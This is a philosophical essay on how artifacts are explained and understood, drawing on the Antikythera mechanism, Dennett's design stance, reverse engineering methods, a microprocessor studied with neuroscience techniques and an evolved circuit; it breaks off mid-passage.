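Much less of the machinery at the front survives. Wright (2025), in *The Antikythera Mechanism as a Mechanical Artefact*, is certain that two concentric parts led to the front dial and turned in the same direction at rates in the ratio 254 to 19, but considers reconstructions of the rest more open to debate.

Freeth and Jones argue that the front also displayed the five planets. An inscription describes the display as a "cosmos" with little spheres, and the main wheel has the remains of pillars and bearings that must have held something. They propose lost gear trains for all five planets, using pins and slots like those used for the Moon. Their proposal accounts for most of these remains, but not for one small pierced block on the wheel, whose purpose they say they don't understand. This doesn't refute the proposal, since even the best theories rarely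 explain everything, as Thagard and Shelley point out.

Wright had already built a working model in 2002 that displayed all the planets using a different arrangement of gears. Freeth and Jones object that it matches the fragments less well and has "avoidable complication". So even if everyone agreed that the front displayed the planets, they could still disagree about how the gears were arranged.

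Researchers also disagree about the reverse case, a gear with several possible functions. By 2012 they agreed about what 29 of the 30 gears did, all but a loose gear in a piece called Fragment D. *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021) offered a new reconstruction of the front, in which this gear, with 63 teeth, helps to drive the display of Venus. Popular Archaeology's *Experts recreate a mechanical Cosmos from the world's first computer* quotes the team as saying that the gear is crucial to reproducing a 462-year planetary cycle.

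Voulgaris, Mouratidis and Vossinakis (2024), in *A Revision for the Draconic Gearing of the Antikythera Mechanism*, connect Fragment D with eclipses instead. An eclipse can happen only when the Moon is near the plane of the Earth's orbit, and the time the Moon takes to return to the same crossing point is a draconic month. Most of the gearing for this cycle is missing, but they consider it necessary to the machine because they start from what a good eclipse predictor should include. However, the Saros dial already predicts eclipses without such gearing, because 223 lunar months contain almost exactly 242 draconic months. Draconic gearing would be useful in an eclipse predictor, but that doesn't show that the maker included it.

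Even the number of days on the front calendar is uncertain. The calendar ring carries Egyptian month names, and the Egyptian year had 365 days. Beneath the ring is a row of holes for a locking pin, apparently so that the user could shift the ring by one day every four years. Only part of the row survives. The 2006 study estimated from the spacing that the full circle had between 363 and 365 holes. *The Antikythera Mechanism – Evidence of a Lunar Calendar*, published by the British Horological Institute in December 2020, reanalyzed the spacing and instead favored a lunar calendar, which would need about 354 holes because twelve lunar months last about 354 days. A 2024 statistical analysis, reported in Popular Science's *The world's oldest mechanical computer used a lunar calendar*, used techniques from gravitational-wave research and also favored a lunar calendar. If this is right, someone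 still has to explain why a lunar ring has Egyptian month names.

A reconstruction can have the right gear ratios and still be unable to run. The maker seems to have cut the teeth by hand with a file, and in one place five layers of gears fit into about seven millimeters. Freeth and Jones report research suggesting that errors in the teeth would have accumulated along the trains and hidden many of the finer variations, including the Moon's uneven motion. Besides this doubt about accuracy, there is the question of whether the lost planetary gears could have turned at all. Adam Wojcik, a member of the 2021 team, said that they still had to prove their design feasible by building it with ancient techniques, and he expected the nested tubes that carry the pointers to be especially difficult. If such a model jammed however carefully people built it, that would be evidence against the design.

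### Dennett's rule and its critics

Researchers who prefer the simpler gear train, or add a gear because an eclipse predictor ought to have one, assume that the machine was well designed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this assumption into a general rule that anyone interpreting an artifact should suppose it is well designed and ask what it would be good for.

The rule is part of Dennett's theory of how people predict what things will do, which *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara et al., 2010) analyzes. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts an object's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the object's parts have functions, are optimally suited to them and are in working order. With a radio, for example, this is far easier than calculating what every electron will do. The intentional stance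 treats the object as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. People choose whichever stance gives accurate predictions with the least effort. They don't need to know the functions in advance, because accurate predictions based on a supposed function support the supposition. The 53-tooth gears support the lunar theory in much this way.

Dennett argues that the designer's intentions are irrelevant to what an artifact is for. People buy old-fashioned irons as doorstops, and a large mainframe computer could anchor a boat.

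The philosophers Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen objected in 2008 that an object can be best at something other than what its maker intended. To someone with an electric iron, the old iron may be much better at holding a door open than at pressing shirts, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a blacksmith made it as a doorstop. The objection matters beyond artifacts because Dennett puts design at the heart of a theory of mind, as van Amerongen points out in *The interpretation of artifacts* (2008).

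The Antikythera mechanism is a less artificial case. If errors in the gear teeth really hid the Moon's uneven motion, the pin and slot displayed it poorly. Someone who asked only what the finished machine did well might conclude that the pin and slot had no function. Researchers think otherwise because these parts would have worked if the maker had cut the teeth more precisely.

Dennett could reply that a design should be judged by the standards of its time. Given the astronomy of the second century BC, the pin and slot are an excellent way to represent the Moon's motion, even if the workmanship was not good enough for the design. This seems the right way to assess an ancient machine, but it brings back the question of what the maker knew, wanted and was able to do. Dennett sometimes appeals to the maker too. In 1995 he described reverse engineering as reconstructing the original engineers'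 reasons.

One could also reply that intentions don't settle an object's function, so an iron used as a doorstop is a doorstop. That may be enough for someone who wants to know what an object does in a house today, but it doesn't help a historian who wants to know why the machine has a gear with 127 teeth.

Vermaas and colleagues suggest that Dennett treats two design stances as one, and that people need both. The "teleological design stance" assumes only that an object and its parts have purposes. The "intentional designer stance" also assumes a rational designer who gave them those purposes. An archaeologist who studies the wear on a stone needs only the first. Freeth and Jones need the second when they argue that the designer was economical and would have avoided unnecessary complication. This seems the best reply, because it lets Dennett count an object as a doorstop without reference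 to its designer, and still appeal to the designer when explaining an ancient artifact. But Dennett must then give up the original theory's ordering, in which the design stance assumes less than the intentional stance, because the intentional designer stance assumes more than either.

Lynne Rudder Baker had raised a different difficulty in 1987. The design stance assumes that nothing is malfunctioning, but whether an artifact malfunctions depends on what its designers or users intend. If so, the design stance already relies on the intentional one. Dennett also applies the design stance to organisms, which nobody intended. If organisms can malfunction regardless of anyone's intentions, he has to treat them differently from artifacts. He could treat them alike only by saying that malfunction never depends on intentions, and Baker thinks that the design stance would then be no different from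 the physical one. Separating the two design stances makes the different treatment easier to accept, but it doesn't explain what makes an organism's failure a malfunction.

### How engineers take a product apart

Engineers who reverse engineer a product usually know what it is for, but they want to find out how its parts contribute to that purpose. In Kevin Otto and Kristin Wood's method, engineers first find out what customers want from the product and hypothesize how it works inside. They then take it apart, removing one component at a time and operating the product without it to see what changes. They use the results to build a model of the product's functions. Finally, they redesign the product using mathematical models, known physical principles and prototypes.

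Removing components raises a problem, because many things affect how a product behaves without being part of its mechanism. An electric screwdriver won't drive screws without a motor or if nobody presses the switch, but only the motor is part of the mechanism. Van Eck (2018), in *On Testing Engineering Design Methods*, distinguishes these cases using the concept of constitutive relevance from the philosophy of science. Pressing the switch is a cause, which comes before its effect and is separate from it, while the motor is a constituent, because its turning is part of the screwdriver's driving a screw.

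Carl Craver proposed identifying constituents by mutual manipulability. For a part to count as a constituent, an engineer must be able to change the behavior of the whole by changing what the part does, and change what the part does by changing the behavior of the whole. Stopping a screwdriver's motor stops it from driving screws, and making the screwdriver drive screws faster means making the motor turn faster. Otto and Wood's removals test only the first condition, so they can't by themselves distinguish a constituent from an outside cause.

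Van Eck uses a hand screwdriver to argue that a user's actions are never constituents. The tool does nothing unless someone turns it, so the user's movements affect the result. But blunting the tip immediately makes the screwdriver worse at driving screws, while the user's hand movements needn't change at that moment. The user may turn it less smoothly later, but that is an ordinary effect that follows a cause. Since the whole can be changed without simultaneously changing the user's actions, van Eck concludes that the actions are causes and not constituents.

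One could object that blunting the tip does not immediately change what the handle does either, and the handle is surely part of the mechanism. The example seems to work only if one has already decided that the handle belongs to the screwdriver and the hand does not. Craver's account requires a constituent to be a part of the whole, but this requirement already excludes the hand, so the blunt tip example is not needed. Van Eck says a full defense of the claim would take more space than the chapter allows.

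The test also needs an object that exists. Engineers can't remove a component from a redesign that is still on paper, although they can estimate the result from their knowledge of similar products. Similarly, researchers can intervene on the lost gears of the Antikythera mechanism only in models and replicas.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Taking parts out one at a time is also a standard method in neuroscience, where researchers study how damage to a region of the brain affects behavior. They can rarely check their conclusions, because nobody knows in detail how the brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor, an artifact with a known design.

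Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were behaviors of an animal.

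For the damage experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on. They then checked whether the processor still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game:

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(These add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of the figures must be slightly off.)

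The 186 transistors that each mattered to only one game are not specialized for that game. They form simple circuits, such as adders, which every program can use, and they matter to one game and not another because the games happen to use the circuits differently while starting up. A neuroscientist with the same result might conclude that some of them were Donkey Kong transistors, which Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". The 1,565 transistors in the last row may not be idle either, because that row would also include any transistor that a game needs only after the first frame.

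The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched on more often when the point most recently drawn on the screen had a particular brightness, just as some neurons respond to particular sights, but the five examples that Jonas and Kording show had nothing directly to do with brightness. The average activity of regions of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation. An analysis of which regions influenced which others correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but for Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few patterns picked out the chip's clock signals and the signal for reading and writing memory. Someone who already knows what a clock signal is for can recognize it, but finding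 it doesn't reveal how the chip processes information.

Students of electrical engineering learn a very different account of the chip. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers. Its arithmetic circuit does this with adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording had all the wiring and could observe every transistor, but they did not arrive at this account with their methods. Polanyi had imagined an investigator in the same position, with a complete physical map of a machine and no grasp of its operational principle.

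Jonas and Kording describe the experiment as a test of standard methods, used naively, on three games over ten simulated seconds each, so it doesn't prove that nobody could recover the account from the wiring. They think they would have learned more by disabling transistors while the chip repeated a single operation, such as one addition. They also say it would have helped to know that processors contain adders, because they could then have searched for one.

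When Otto and Wood's engineers take apart a wok, they know that it heats food, they have a good idea of what its parts might do, and most of its parts do something noticeable. By contrast, a single transistor in an adder does nothing anyone would recognize as adding. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that researchers don't know what the brain's equivalents of adders and registers are, or whether it has any. Researchers working on the Antikythera mechanism had only a third of the machine, but they knew from Babylonian and Greek astronomy to look for the numbers 19, 223, 235 and 254.

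## In what sense explaining an artifact reverses designing it

The researchers who reconstructed the Antikythera mechanism started with corroded gears and worked back to what its maker wanted it to display. According to the reversal thesis, anyone who explains an artifact does something similar. But a person explaining a phonograph usually knows from the start that it records voices, so it isn't obvious what they would be working back to.

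The wording of the thesis comes from Terfloth and colleagues, who credit the idea to de Ridder's 2007 dissertation without quoting it or giving a page. *Sobre a explicação tecnológica* (Szczepanik 2021), a Portuguese-language survey of work on technological explanation, quotes the dissertation with page numbers, and the quoted passages are more cautious than the thesis. In one, de Ridder says that nobody can infer a physical description directly from a functional one, or the reverse, and that we need both without knowing how they are related. In another, he says that designers, engineers and technicians give explanations when they describe how and why something works. None of the quoted passages mentions tracing decisions backward, so it is safest to treat the thesis as Terfloth and colleagues' reading of de Ridder. That reading is natural, since he describes design as a transition from a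 desired function to a physical structure.

### Four meanings of "reverse"

Terfloth and colleagues say that explaining is the reverse of designing "in a sense", and the word "reverse" could mean at least four things.

Explaining an artifact could reverse designing it in the sense that the known and the unknown change places. A designer knows the function and looks for a structure, whereas an archaeologist with an unfamiliar stone tool has the structure and looks for the function. But someone explaining a phonograph knows both and only has to show how the structure performs the function. The listener may even be in the designer's position, knowing what the device does and wanting to know what could be inside it.

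The reversal could also mean that the reasoning runs in the opposite direction. De Ridder's bottom-up explanation runs opposite to design, since it goes from the foil and the groove to the recorded voice. His top-down explanation goes the same way as design, dividing the overall behavior into pieces until each piece has parts that perform it. But designers also reason from the bottom up when they analyze a proposed structure.

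Kroes writes that in archaeology the function explains the structure, while "in design the structure explains the function". For example, somebody's wish to cut things explains why a stone tool has a sharp edge, and the sharp edge explains why the tool cuts. Both of de Ridder's strategies are like design in this respect, because the parts explain the behavior whether the explainer mentions them first or last.

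Finally, an explainer might go through the designer's decisions from last to first. In the textbook account of design, someone designing a phonograph would decide to store sound as marks, then to make the marks by denting foil, and then how many grooves to cut per inch. A top-down explanation covers these choices in the same order. A bottom-up explanation starts with the grooves, so it reverses the order, if it mentions choices at all. Archaeologists also tend to start with details such as the number of teeth on a gear, though they may learn the purpose early on from an inscription.

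| | Design | Top-down explanation | Bottom-up explanation | Archaeology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and sought | function known, structure sought | both known, connection sought | both known, connection sought | structure known, function sought |
| Direction of reasoning | function to structure | same as design | reversed | reversed |
| What explains what | structure explains function | same as design | same as design | reversed |
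| Order of decisions | general to detailed | same as design | reversed, if mentioned | mostly reversed |

Archaeology reverses design in all four respects, bottom-up explanation in two, and top-down explanation in none. This is awkward for a thesis credited to de Ridder, because he thinks top-down explanations are enough for most everyday purposes.

The order in which people present an explanation is a separate matter. In *Adding Why to What?*, Terfloth, Schaffer and colleagues (2023) recorded 20 people explaining the board game Quarto! and found that they usually described the pieces, board and rules first and turned later to why these mattered for playing well. This order seems to run from structure to function, but the explainers chose it for teaching reasons. When they watched the recordings afterward, they said they had wanted to cover the basic components before anything more complex.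 This doesn't suggest that they were retracing the decisions of the game's inventor, Blaise Müller.

### Kroes's different contrast

Kroes also uses the word "reverse", but to compare two kinds of explanation rather than explanation with design. He says that a technological explanation is the reverse of a functional explanation, in which the function accounts for the structure.

De Ridder uses the example of a CD player, which can be explained both functionally and technologically. If someone asks why the player contains a laser, a functional explanation is that the laser reads the tiny bumps on the disc. If they then ask how a laser can read bumps, a technological explanation has to describe how light reflects from the disc and what the player does with the reflection.

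The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to turn functional explanations into deductions. For the CD player, the premises are that players with a certain organization play music and that they would not do so without a laser, and the conclusion is that they must contain one. De Ridder objects that some other component might do the same job. It then follows only that the player must contain a laser or something equivalent, which is not very informative. Engineers develop equivalent components on purpose, for example to avoid infringing a patent. The function therefore can't explain why the player has a laser instead of one of the alternatives.

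Kroes's contrast creates a difficulty for the reversal thesis. He holds that a design already contains a technological explanation, at least implicitly. De Ridder similarly expects engineers to be able to say how and why their designs work. According to Szczepanik, de Ridder thinks we would otherwise seriously doubt their abilities. But if the designer already has the explanation, someone who gives it to a customer is repeating part of the design work, not reversing it. The archaeologist's functional explanation does reverse that part.

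A defender of the thesis can accept all this and reply that the thesis concerns the design decisions, not the explanation that justifies the result. Terfloth and colleagues state the thesis this way when they say that explainers trace design decisions backward.

### An argument from design decisions

One can reconstruct the argument behind this version of the thesis as follows:

1. Designers link an artifact's function to its structure by making decisions.
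2. To explain the artifact, a person needs those links.
3. A person can follow the links backward, from the structure to the function.
4. Therefore, explaining an artifact is going through its design in reverse.

The argument depends on what a "link" is. One link in Edison's phonograph is causal. The screw thread matches the groove, so the point stays over the groove. Another link is Edison's reason for choosing ten turns to the inch. Designers need both kinds of link, but someone who wants to know how the phonograph works needs only the causal kind.

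### Tidied design histories

The first premise suggests that designers make decisions in an orderly series, but they seldom do. An explainer who presents the buzzer as the result of a direct sequence of decisions, starting from the need to announce visitors, may be describing a sequence that no designer followed.

Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A rational design process: How and why to fake it*, defend such invented paths. Many people had looked for a way to derive a program systematically from a precise statement of requirements. Parnas and Clements argue that nobody will design a real product this way, but that programmers can write documentation that makes it look as if they had. They describe the ideal process as a sequence of documents to produce, and recommend trying to follow it even though programmers will fall short.

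Parnas and Clements recommend faking because the documents are useful, not for the sake of appearances. In an earlier version of the paper, they explained that the documents give reviewers something to check, programmers something to refer to while writing the code, and maintenance programmers a guide to the finished software. The documents are only useful if the team keeps them all up to date, so that they describe the program that exists.

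A maintenance programmer needs an explanation of an artifact, and the faked history is probably more useful for this than the true one, because it shows why each part of the program is there rather than how the team arrived at it through false starts. Philosophers call such an account a rational reconstruction, because it gives the reasons that would justify a result and leaves out how people reached it. So the first premise is more plausible if we take it to mean only that one can justify a design by a series of links. The explainer would then be reversing that justification rather than the history of the design.

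This change creates two problems, however. First, a program may store dates in a clumsy format only because an abandoned early version required it. A tidy justification will contain no good reason for the format, so a programmer who wants to know why it is there needs the actual history. Second, there may be several equally good justifications. Van Eck found three published decomposition methods that would divide the function of the same electric screwdriver differently. The screwdriver may therefore have three rational reconstructions even though it has only one history, in which case there is no single design for an explainer to reverse.

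Not every design decision links a function to a structure. *The Design Process*, an overview of research on engineering design, contrasts Herbert Simon, who saw designing as making rational choices among the available alternatives, with Louis Bucciarelli, who saw it more as a social process in which people with different stakes negotiate. If two departments wanted different sizes of doorbell and settled on a size in between, someone explaining the size would trace it back to a compromise between the departments, not to the function of announcing visitors.

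### Explaining an artifact without the designer's reasons

De Ridder's own work provides the main objection to the second premise. In his account of mechanistic explanation, explaining how an artifact works and explaining why somebody designed it are separate tasks. If he is right, a person could understand every step by which the phonograph reproduces a voice without knowing anything about what Edison was thinking.

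Engineers' reasons can also be false. The Swedish engineer Mårten Triewald, who published a description of the Newcomen engine in 1734, believed that steam was "nothing but moist air". He therefore thought that the engine got its power from the expansion of heated air. Kroes reports how Triewald explained where all the air comes from when water boils. Triewald said that all water contains an immeasurable quantity of air, and that anyone could prove this by leaving some water under the glass of an air pump.

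Water does give off air under an air pump, but far too little. A liter of water at room temperature holds about 20 milliliters of dissolved air, and it boils away into roughly 1,700 liters of steam. The theory also fails when the operator injects cold water. Triewald says that the water robs the hot air of "its expanding power", so that it shrinks. But the pressure of a trapped gas is proportional to its absolute temperature. If the cylinder had contained only air, cooling it from 100 to 20 degrees Celsius would have left

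293 K / 373 K ≈ 0.79

of the original pressure. The atmosphere would have pushed the piston down with only about a fifth of its full force. Steam is different because it turns back into a small amount of water and leaves a partial vacuum.

Kroes still credits Triewald with a detailed understanding of how the engine generates power. That seems fair, because the explanation requires only that heating water fills the cylinder and that cooling the contents creates a vacuum. Both facts were well established, and neither depends on what steam is. Someone explaining the engine today can keep those two steps and leave out the moist air.

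Triewald was describing an engine that Thomas Newcomen had invented, so moist air may have played no part in its design. But a designer could easily have held the same belief. The explainer would then have to choose between describing the designer's reasoning accurately and describing the engine accurately.

A defender could reply that the important reasons would still hold after the correction. Whoever decided to inject cold water could have done so because cooling makes a vacuum, and that reason is good whatever fills the cylinder. This reply is reasonable and probably covers many cases in which engineers built successful machines on mistaken theories. But the explainer is then checking the designer's reasons against the mechanism and keeping only those that fit, which means that the mechanism is what explains the artifact.

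The second premise is therefore false of explanations of how an artifact works. It is much more plausible for explanations of why an artifact has one structure rather than another, which Szczepanik also counts as part of technological explanation. Engineers usually start with several sketches that differ in cost, feasibility and attractiveness, and explaining the result includes saying why they preferred one of them. Describing the artifact's mechanism can't explain that preference, because each of the rejected sketches might also have worked.

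### Following the links backward

Suppose the designer had good reasons and the explainer wants to know them. According to the third premise, the explainer can work out the function from the structure, but this is harder than reversing a series of steps one already knows.

Different structures can serve the same function, and a single structure can serve several. An investigator who starts from a buzzer might conclude that it announces visitors, signals that a kitchen timer has finished or warns a driver that a car door is open. Someone who goes from a function to a structure and back may therefore end up with a different function. Neither step gives exactly one result for each starting point, so neither can be the inverse of the other in the mathematical sense.

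Designers and investigators narrow the possibilities with different kinds of information. A designer can ask what the client is willing to pay, while an investigator can ask where people found the object, what is written on it and what else they found nearby. Even if the investigator identifies the right function, the rejected alternatives remain hidden, because a finished buzzer contains no trace of the lamp the designer considered first. Some engineers record which alternatives they rejected and why, and an investigator with such a record can trace their decisions backward with some confidence.

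Some design decisions are never recorded. Szczepanik points to a passage in de Ridder's dissertation about "knowledge-in-action", the know-how that professionals show in what they do. They notice what matters and make judgments without first thinking explicitly about them, and they are hardly aware of doing so. Such knowledge is difficult to put into words. An experienced engineer might thicken a bracket because it looked too thin. Another engineer could later calculate that the thicker bracket was necessary, but that would be a new justification, not the designer's own.

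### Features that serve no function of the artifact

The third premise also assumes that the path backward ends at the artifact's function. Vaesen (2011), in *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, argues that it often ends at some other goal, because only some of a designer's goals concern what the artifact is for. For example, Microsoft keeps the source code of its word processor closed to protect its trade secrets, not to help people write letters, which they can do just as well with open-source programs.

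Vaesen's most detailed example is a shop scale. The British firm W&T Avery introduced the Avery 1770 in 1983 and began redesigning it almost immediately, because it expected more competition. The new model, the A600, came out in 1986. It did the same job with four main components instead of eight, and workers could add all of them to the base from directly above. The company could assemble the scale faster and in less space, buy and store fewer parts, and expect fewer defects. These were benefits to the manufacturer, so an account of how the A600 weighs a bag of apples would not explain why it has four components.

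BMW's cars are similar. In the late 1980s the company set up a pilot plant in Landshut to learn how to take old cars apart, then changed its design requirements to make this easier. One change was to use fewer permanent joints, which can't be undone without damage. Permanent joints hold a car together just as well on the road, but joints that can be undone allowed the company to sell undamaged components as spare parts.

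Vaesen directs this objection at de Ridder, who wrote that people design artifacts for the behavior associated with their functions, so this behavior is what typically needs explaining. The objection goes too far as a criticism of de Ridder's account of mechanisms. De Ridder says only that how an artifact works is one of the things to explain, and an explanation of how a scale weighs things can leave out manufacturing without being defective. Vaesen is right, though, that explaining the scale's whole structure requires more than its mechanism and function.

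Vaesen rejects the response of enlarging the function, so that the A600 is for weighing goods *and* being easy to assemble. He uses an example from medicine. In the 1920s, a device called the Tricho System removed unwanted facial hair with X-rays. Clients received four-minute doses, often weekly for several months. The treatment worked but caused skin inflammation and cancer, and the US Food and Drug Administration banned the device in the 1940s. If a modern razor had the function "safe hair removal" and the Tricho System just "hair removal", each would perform its own function well, and it would be hard to say why the razor is better. The list of things a razor should not do is also endless, from making the noise of an airplane to electrocuting its owner, and a function that included them all would be useless as a description.

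It is better to change the thesis than the notion of function. Designers also work from commercial requirements such as cost. If the thesis is that explainers trace design decisions back to all the requirements, including the manufacturer's, Vaesen's examples fit it. They even support it, because the A600's four components make sense only to someone who knows what its designers were trying to achieve.

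Some of the examples still don't fit easily. According to an estimate that Vaesen cites, the original release of Windows 95 had more than 13,000 defects that Microsoft planned to fix later, because it wanted to reach the market early. Microsoft decided to leave the defects in, but it didn't decide to create any particular one.

The shape of an ordinary screw also reflects decisions, but the person who designed the screw did not make most of them. In 1841 Joseph Whitworth proposed a standard thread with an angle of 55 degrees. In 1864 William Sellers proposed an angle of 60 degrees and a flattened tip in place of a rounded one, which made screws much easier to produce. Today's international standards are based on Sellers's specifications. An engineer can choose a 60-degree thread today without knowing any of this, so tracing the engineer's reasons would show only that the thread follows the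 standard.

### The question and the person asking it

Szczepanik reports an even wider view from the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who wants a theory of technological explanation to cover how an artifact became what it is, what role it plays in people's lives and what happens to social structures when people adopt it. For Pitt, an artifact is a system of related parts and may also belong to a larger system. Szczepanik applies this to the combustion engine. Each part contributes to the engine's operation, but the engine also depends on car manufacturers, filling stations, repair shops, oil companies and governments that support the whole arrangement.

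On a view like Pitt's, "explain this engine" isn't yet a definite request, because the right explanation depends on what someone wants to know. It also depends on who is asking. De Ridder imagines a car buyer who knows nothing about cars but asks why a car contains a carburetor, to impress the salesperson. The salesperson answers that it mixes fuel with air into the explosive mixture the engine needs, which will probably satisfy the buyer. Someone with a special interest in cars would go on to ask how the carburetor does this, and the answer would baffle the first buyer.

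Retracing the design would not answer either buyer very well, because the first needs only a function and the second needs a mechanism. It would suit a third person who asks why the manufacturer chose this carburetor over another. Szczepanik's list of what technological explanations should cover also includes how to use an artifact properly, why it has broken down and how to dispose of it safely. Someone who asks what should happen to a nuclear power station's waste may learn something from the station's design, but the designers may never have decided the matter.

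A wiring diagram shows why a lamp comes on, but not why its switch is next to the door. Szczepanik observes that designers and users have reached a sort of consensus about where switches should go. To explain the switch's position, one has to mention people coming into a dark room and where they expect to find a switch. In this case the explainer does go back from a feature of the structure to a human purpose, which fits the reversal thesis.

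### A circuit without a designer's layout

All these artifacts had designers who chose their structures, or at least could have chosen differently. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an artifact that had no such designer. Thompson used a chip made up of many small cells, whose functions and connections a user can change after the chip is made. An engineer would normally work out a suitable arrangement, but Thompson left this to an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection.

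Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) describes the task as distinguishing a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one. The algorithm generated arrangements, tested each on the real chip and scored it. It then produced the next generation from those that came closest to doing the task. After thousands of generations, the chip could tell the signals apart without external components or the clock that engineers normally use to synchronize a digital circuit.

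The circuit has a function because Thompson wanted something that could tell the signals apart and selected this arrangement to do it. He also chose the chip, the task and the scoring method. But nobody decided that a given cell should be connected to its neighbor, or divided the task into sub-functions and looked for cells to perform them. So the argument's first premise is true of the experiment but not of the circuit's layout.

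It still makes sense to ask how the circuit works, though finding out is difficult. Some cells looked unnecessary because no path of connections led from them to the output. Yet holding them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. A wiring diagram therefore isn't enough to explain the circuit, and an investigator has to consider physical effects that engineers usually try to keep from affecting a circuit's behavior. Such a bottom-up explanation could succeed completely without reversing any decision about the layout.

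A defender might say that selection substitutes for a designer's decisions. A connection survived because arrangements that included it scored well, so an investigator could save every generation and trace the improvements backward. This record would show which arrangements did better but, unlike a designer's reasons, would not explain why. A connection can survive by luck or because it accompanied a useful one, and the process does not require each cell to have a job that a person could name.

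The circuit also counts against Kroes's claim that a design contains an explanation of how the artifact will perform its function. Thompson had a complete description from which somebody could configure a chip. His evidence that the arrangement worked came from measurements, which he could make without understanding the circuit at all.

Trained neural networks are a much larger case of the same kind. People choose a network's general layout, its training data and the goal of training, but an automatic procedure sets the strengths of the connections inside it. Researchers who study these networks often call their work reverse engineering, although there is no engineer's plan for the connections to recover. The mechanisms of large networks have proved hard to explain completely, partly because of the networks' size. Because nobody designed the connections, researchers also can't ask what a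 sensible maker would have wanted a particular connection to do, as students of the Antikythera mechanism could ask about its parts.

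## Understanding an artifact as the ability to move between function and structure

By the movement criterion, which Terfloth and colleagues credit to de Ridder's dissertation, understanding an artifact means being able to move flexibly between its function and its structure. Understanding can't consist only in knowing what the designer decided, because an investigator could come to understand how Thompson's evolved circuit works even though nobody chose its connections.

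Terfloth and colleagues don't define this movement. One way to make it exact is to divide it into three abilities:

1. Given a function or sub-function, the person can find the parts that realize it and say why they do.
2. Given a part, the person can say what it contributes to the artifact's function.
3. Given a change to the structure, the person can say how it would affect the function, and given a change to the function, how the structure would have to change.

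If we ask someone who understands Edison's phonograph what keeps the hard point over the groove, they should name the screw thread on the shaft and add that its ten threads to the inch match the groove's ten turns. If we point to the light spring, they should say that it holds the finer point against the dents during playback.

Now suppose we want the phonograph to record for twice as long. If the cylinder is L inches long, has g turns of groove to the inch and rotates n times a minute, the recording time in minutes is

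t = gL/n

We could double g by cutting twenty turns of the groove to the inch. But the old screw would still move the cylinder a tenth of an inch per rotation, while the turns would now be a twentieth of an inch apart. After one rotation the point would be over the wrong turn, so the screw needs twenty threads to the inch as well. We could also halve n, but this would squeeze the dents closer together. Someone who understands the phonograph can work all this out from the request for a longer recording.

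A person with a complete list of an artifact's parts and sub-functions could find parts and say what they contribute by looking them up. But the list wouldn't show why the parts realize the sub-functions or how to predict the effect of a change.

### What abilities add to knowing facts

Several philosophers think understanding anything, not just an artifact, involves abilities like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes Alison Hills's example of someone who believes people should donate to charity because the neediest have a claim on our help. A person can accept this on somebody's word with only a dim sense of how the two ideas are related. Hills thinks understanding also requires "cognitive control", the ability to draw a variety of inferences from the relationship. Similarly, a museum visitor may learn from a guide that the point stays over the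 groove because of the screw. A visitor with cognitive control could infer that a finer groove needs a finer screw.

*Understanding as representation manipulability* (Wilkenfeld, 2013) explains understanding in terms of mental representations that a person can manipulate. Whether a representation counts depends on what it lets the person do. An engineer who pictures the phonograph's moving parts and one who thinks in equations would both understand it if their representations let them do the right things with it.

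*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the ability account that Henk de Regt developed for science. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent. A theory is intelligible to scientists if it has qualities that help them use it, which depends partly on their skills. One test is whether they can recognize the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculations. Someone who passed a similar test for the phonograph would know at once that turning the cylinder faster during playback raises the pitch of the voice. De Regt adds to Hills's and Wilkenfeld's accounts the idea that the same theory may be intelligible to one community and not to another.

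In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) draws attention to a different ability, that of recognizing instances of a property, which is roughly what it means to grasp the property. A person might reason well about diaphragms on paper but be unable to pick one out in an opened phonograph. The movement criterion also covers this ability if finding the parts means finding them in the machine and not only on a list.

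Some philosophers doubt that understanding requires special abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Emily Sullivan's point that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. For example, I know that a traffic light is red only if I would have noticed had it been green. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". They may be right, but the movement criterion doesn't depend on whether the abilities are special. It describes what people who understand an artifact can do, and they might be able to do it simply because they know many facts about what depends on what.

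### De Jong and De Haro's account

None of these accounts is specifically about artifacts, but *Technological Understanding* (De Jong and De Haro, 2025) adapts de Regt's theory to them. It defines technological understanding as the ability to recognize how to achieve a practical aim using a technological artifact. Strictly speaking, a person understands the aim by means of the artifact, just as a scientist understands a phenomenon by means of a theory. For example, a person understands how to stay dry in the rain if they can foresee that an umbrella will shelter them and that it will work less well in strong wind.

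De Jong and De Haro divide an artifact into a physical structure X, a phenomenon P that the structure produces, and a direct aim a that the phenomenon achieves. They write this as t = ⟨X, P, a⟩. The direct aim serves an ultimate aim A, which is not part of the artifact, because the same artifact can serve other ultimate aims. Their main examples are a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner and a superconducting quantum computer, and the door buzzer can be divided in the same way:

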